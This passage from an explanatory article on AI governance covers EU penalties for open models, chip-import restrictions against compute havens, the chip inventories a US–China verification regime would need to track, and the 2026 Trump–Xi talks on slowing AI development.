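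Europe has a similar problem. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those that pose systemic risk, so a large Chinese open model can face the same safety duties as a closed American one. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.AI, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025 according to CAISI, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its revenue for the year. Z.AI could avoid future fines by withdrawing from Europe, but copies of its models would remain on European computers.

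A strict rule can also spread through the California Effect, in which companies follow one country's rule everywhere, but Josephson gave this only a 20% chance for rules based on training compute. A waiting period on internal research might spread better than a compute threshold if it applied to a developer's work worldwide, because a company with a single research program can't easily delay it for one country and not for others. But either rule spreads this way only if companies want to stay in the strict market, and a developer that sells mostly in China may not.

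Foreign developers also want chips. In a 2025 paper on institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed restricting chip imports to counter compute havens, which are countries that attract AI data centers by promising light oversight. An international agency would certify each country's rules on frontier development, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield modeled the arrangement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to chips as the reward for joining.

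Threatening to withhold advanced chips could work well against a small country that hopes to host AI development that others forbid. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates can't make these chips, and any savings from lax rules would be worth little without them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already makes a related threat when it warns of stricter licensing for countries that tolerate smuggling, though that penalizes evasion of chip rules rather than weak AI rules.

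Belfield's plan is much weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips and already has trouble buying American ones. The plan also can't remove chips that a country has already installed, and better methods let those chips do more each year. The United States would also have trouble demanding that other countries regulate frontier development while its own federal review remains voluntary.

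### What an agreement would have to verify

None of these methods binds China to a limit on research, so a long delay would need its consent. Each government would then have to check that the other was keeping its promise.

At a minimum, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether large groups of them are training models or serving customers. To enforce a waiting period, they would also need to know which models researchers were using inside each laboratory. They would also have to look for undeclared data centers.

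Inspectors looking for missing AI chips would have a job comparable to that of nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect missing separated plutonium within a month. A similar standard for AI could start from a training run of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,500 H100s could complete that run in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, so inspectors would need to notice missing chips well within three months.

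Those 32,500 chips are about 0.7% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP expects Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026. An inspector who accounted for 99% of the 4.6 million could still miss enough for the run. The starting inventory would also be uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a range 40 times as wide as the number needed. China would have to declare chips that its companies were not supposed to have, and the United States would probably have to promise not to punish them for it.

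Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays about the same from year to year. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore need stricter limits every year, or some control over the research that produces those methods.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly hopeful about verification in the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

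Even with perfect inspections, the United States and China might want different terms. A rule that slows both sides equally preserves the American lead, which gives China little reason to sign. A fixed ceiling on capability lets China catch up, because American companies would stop at the ceiling and Chinese ones would reach it some months later. The United States might still accept a ceiling if it thought systems above it were too dangerous for anyone to build.

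### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was much easier to agree on than a limit on research would be, because neither country had to give up anything it wanted or admit an inspector.

AI was high on the agenda when Trump and Xi prepared to meet in September 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed this to concern about catastrophic risks. The signs before the meeting were mixed at best. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi promoted a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. The executive behind the pacing proposal had also conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

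Trump and Xi then held three days of talks in Washington. As Trump left the White House on September 26, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected working with China on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*.

Lifland and colleagues would not wait for that to change. They think the United States could begin with domestic limits and try to extend them to other countries later. Starting at home would reduce the American lead, but it would also let engineers test monitoring equipment and auditors learn what cheating looks like. If American laboratories already had tested equipment and experienced auditors, China could more easily check whether the United States was keeping a promise, and the United States would have a working system to ask China to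 copy.
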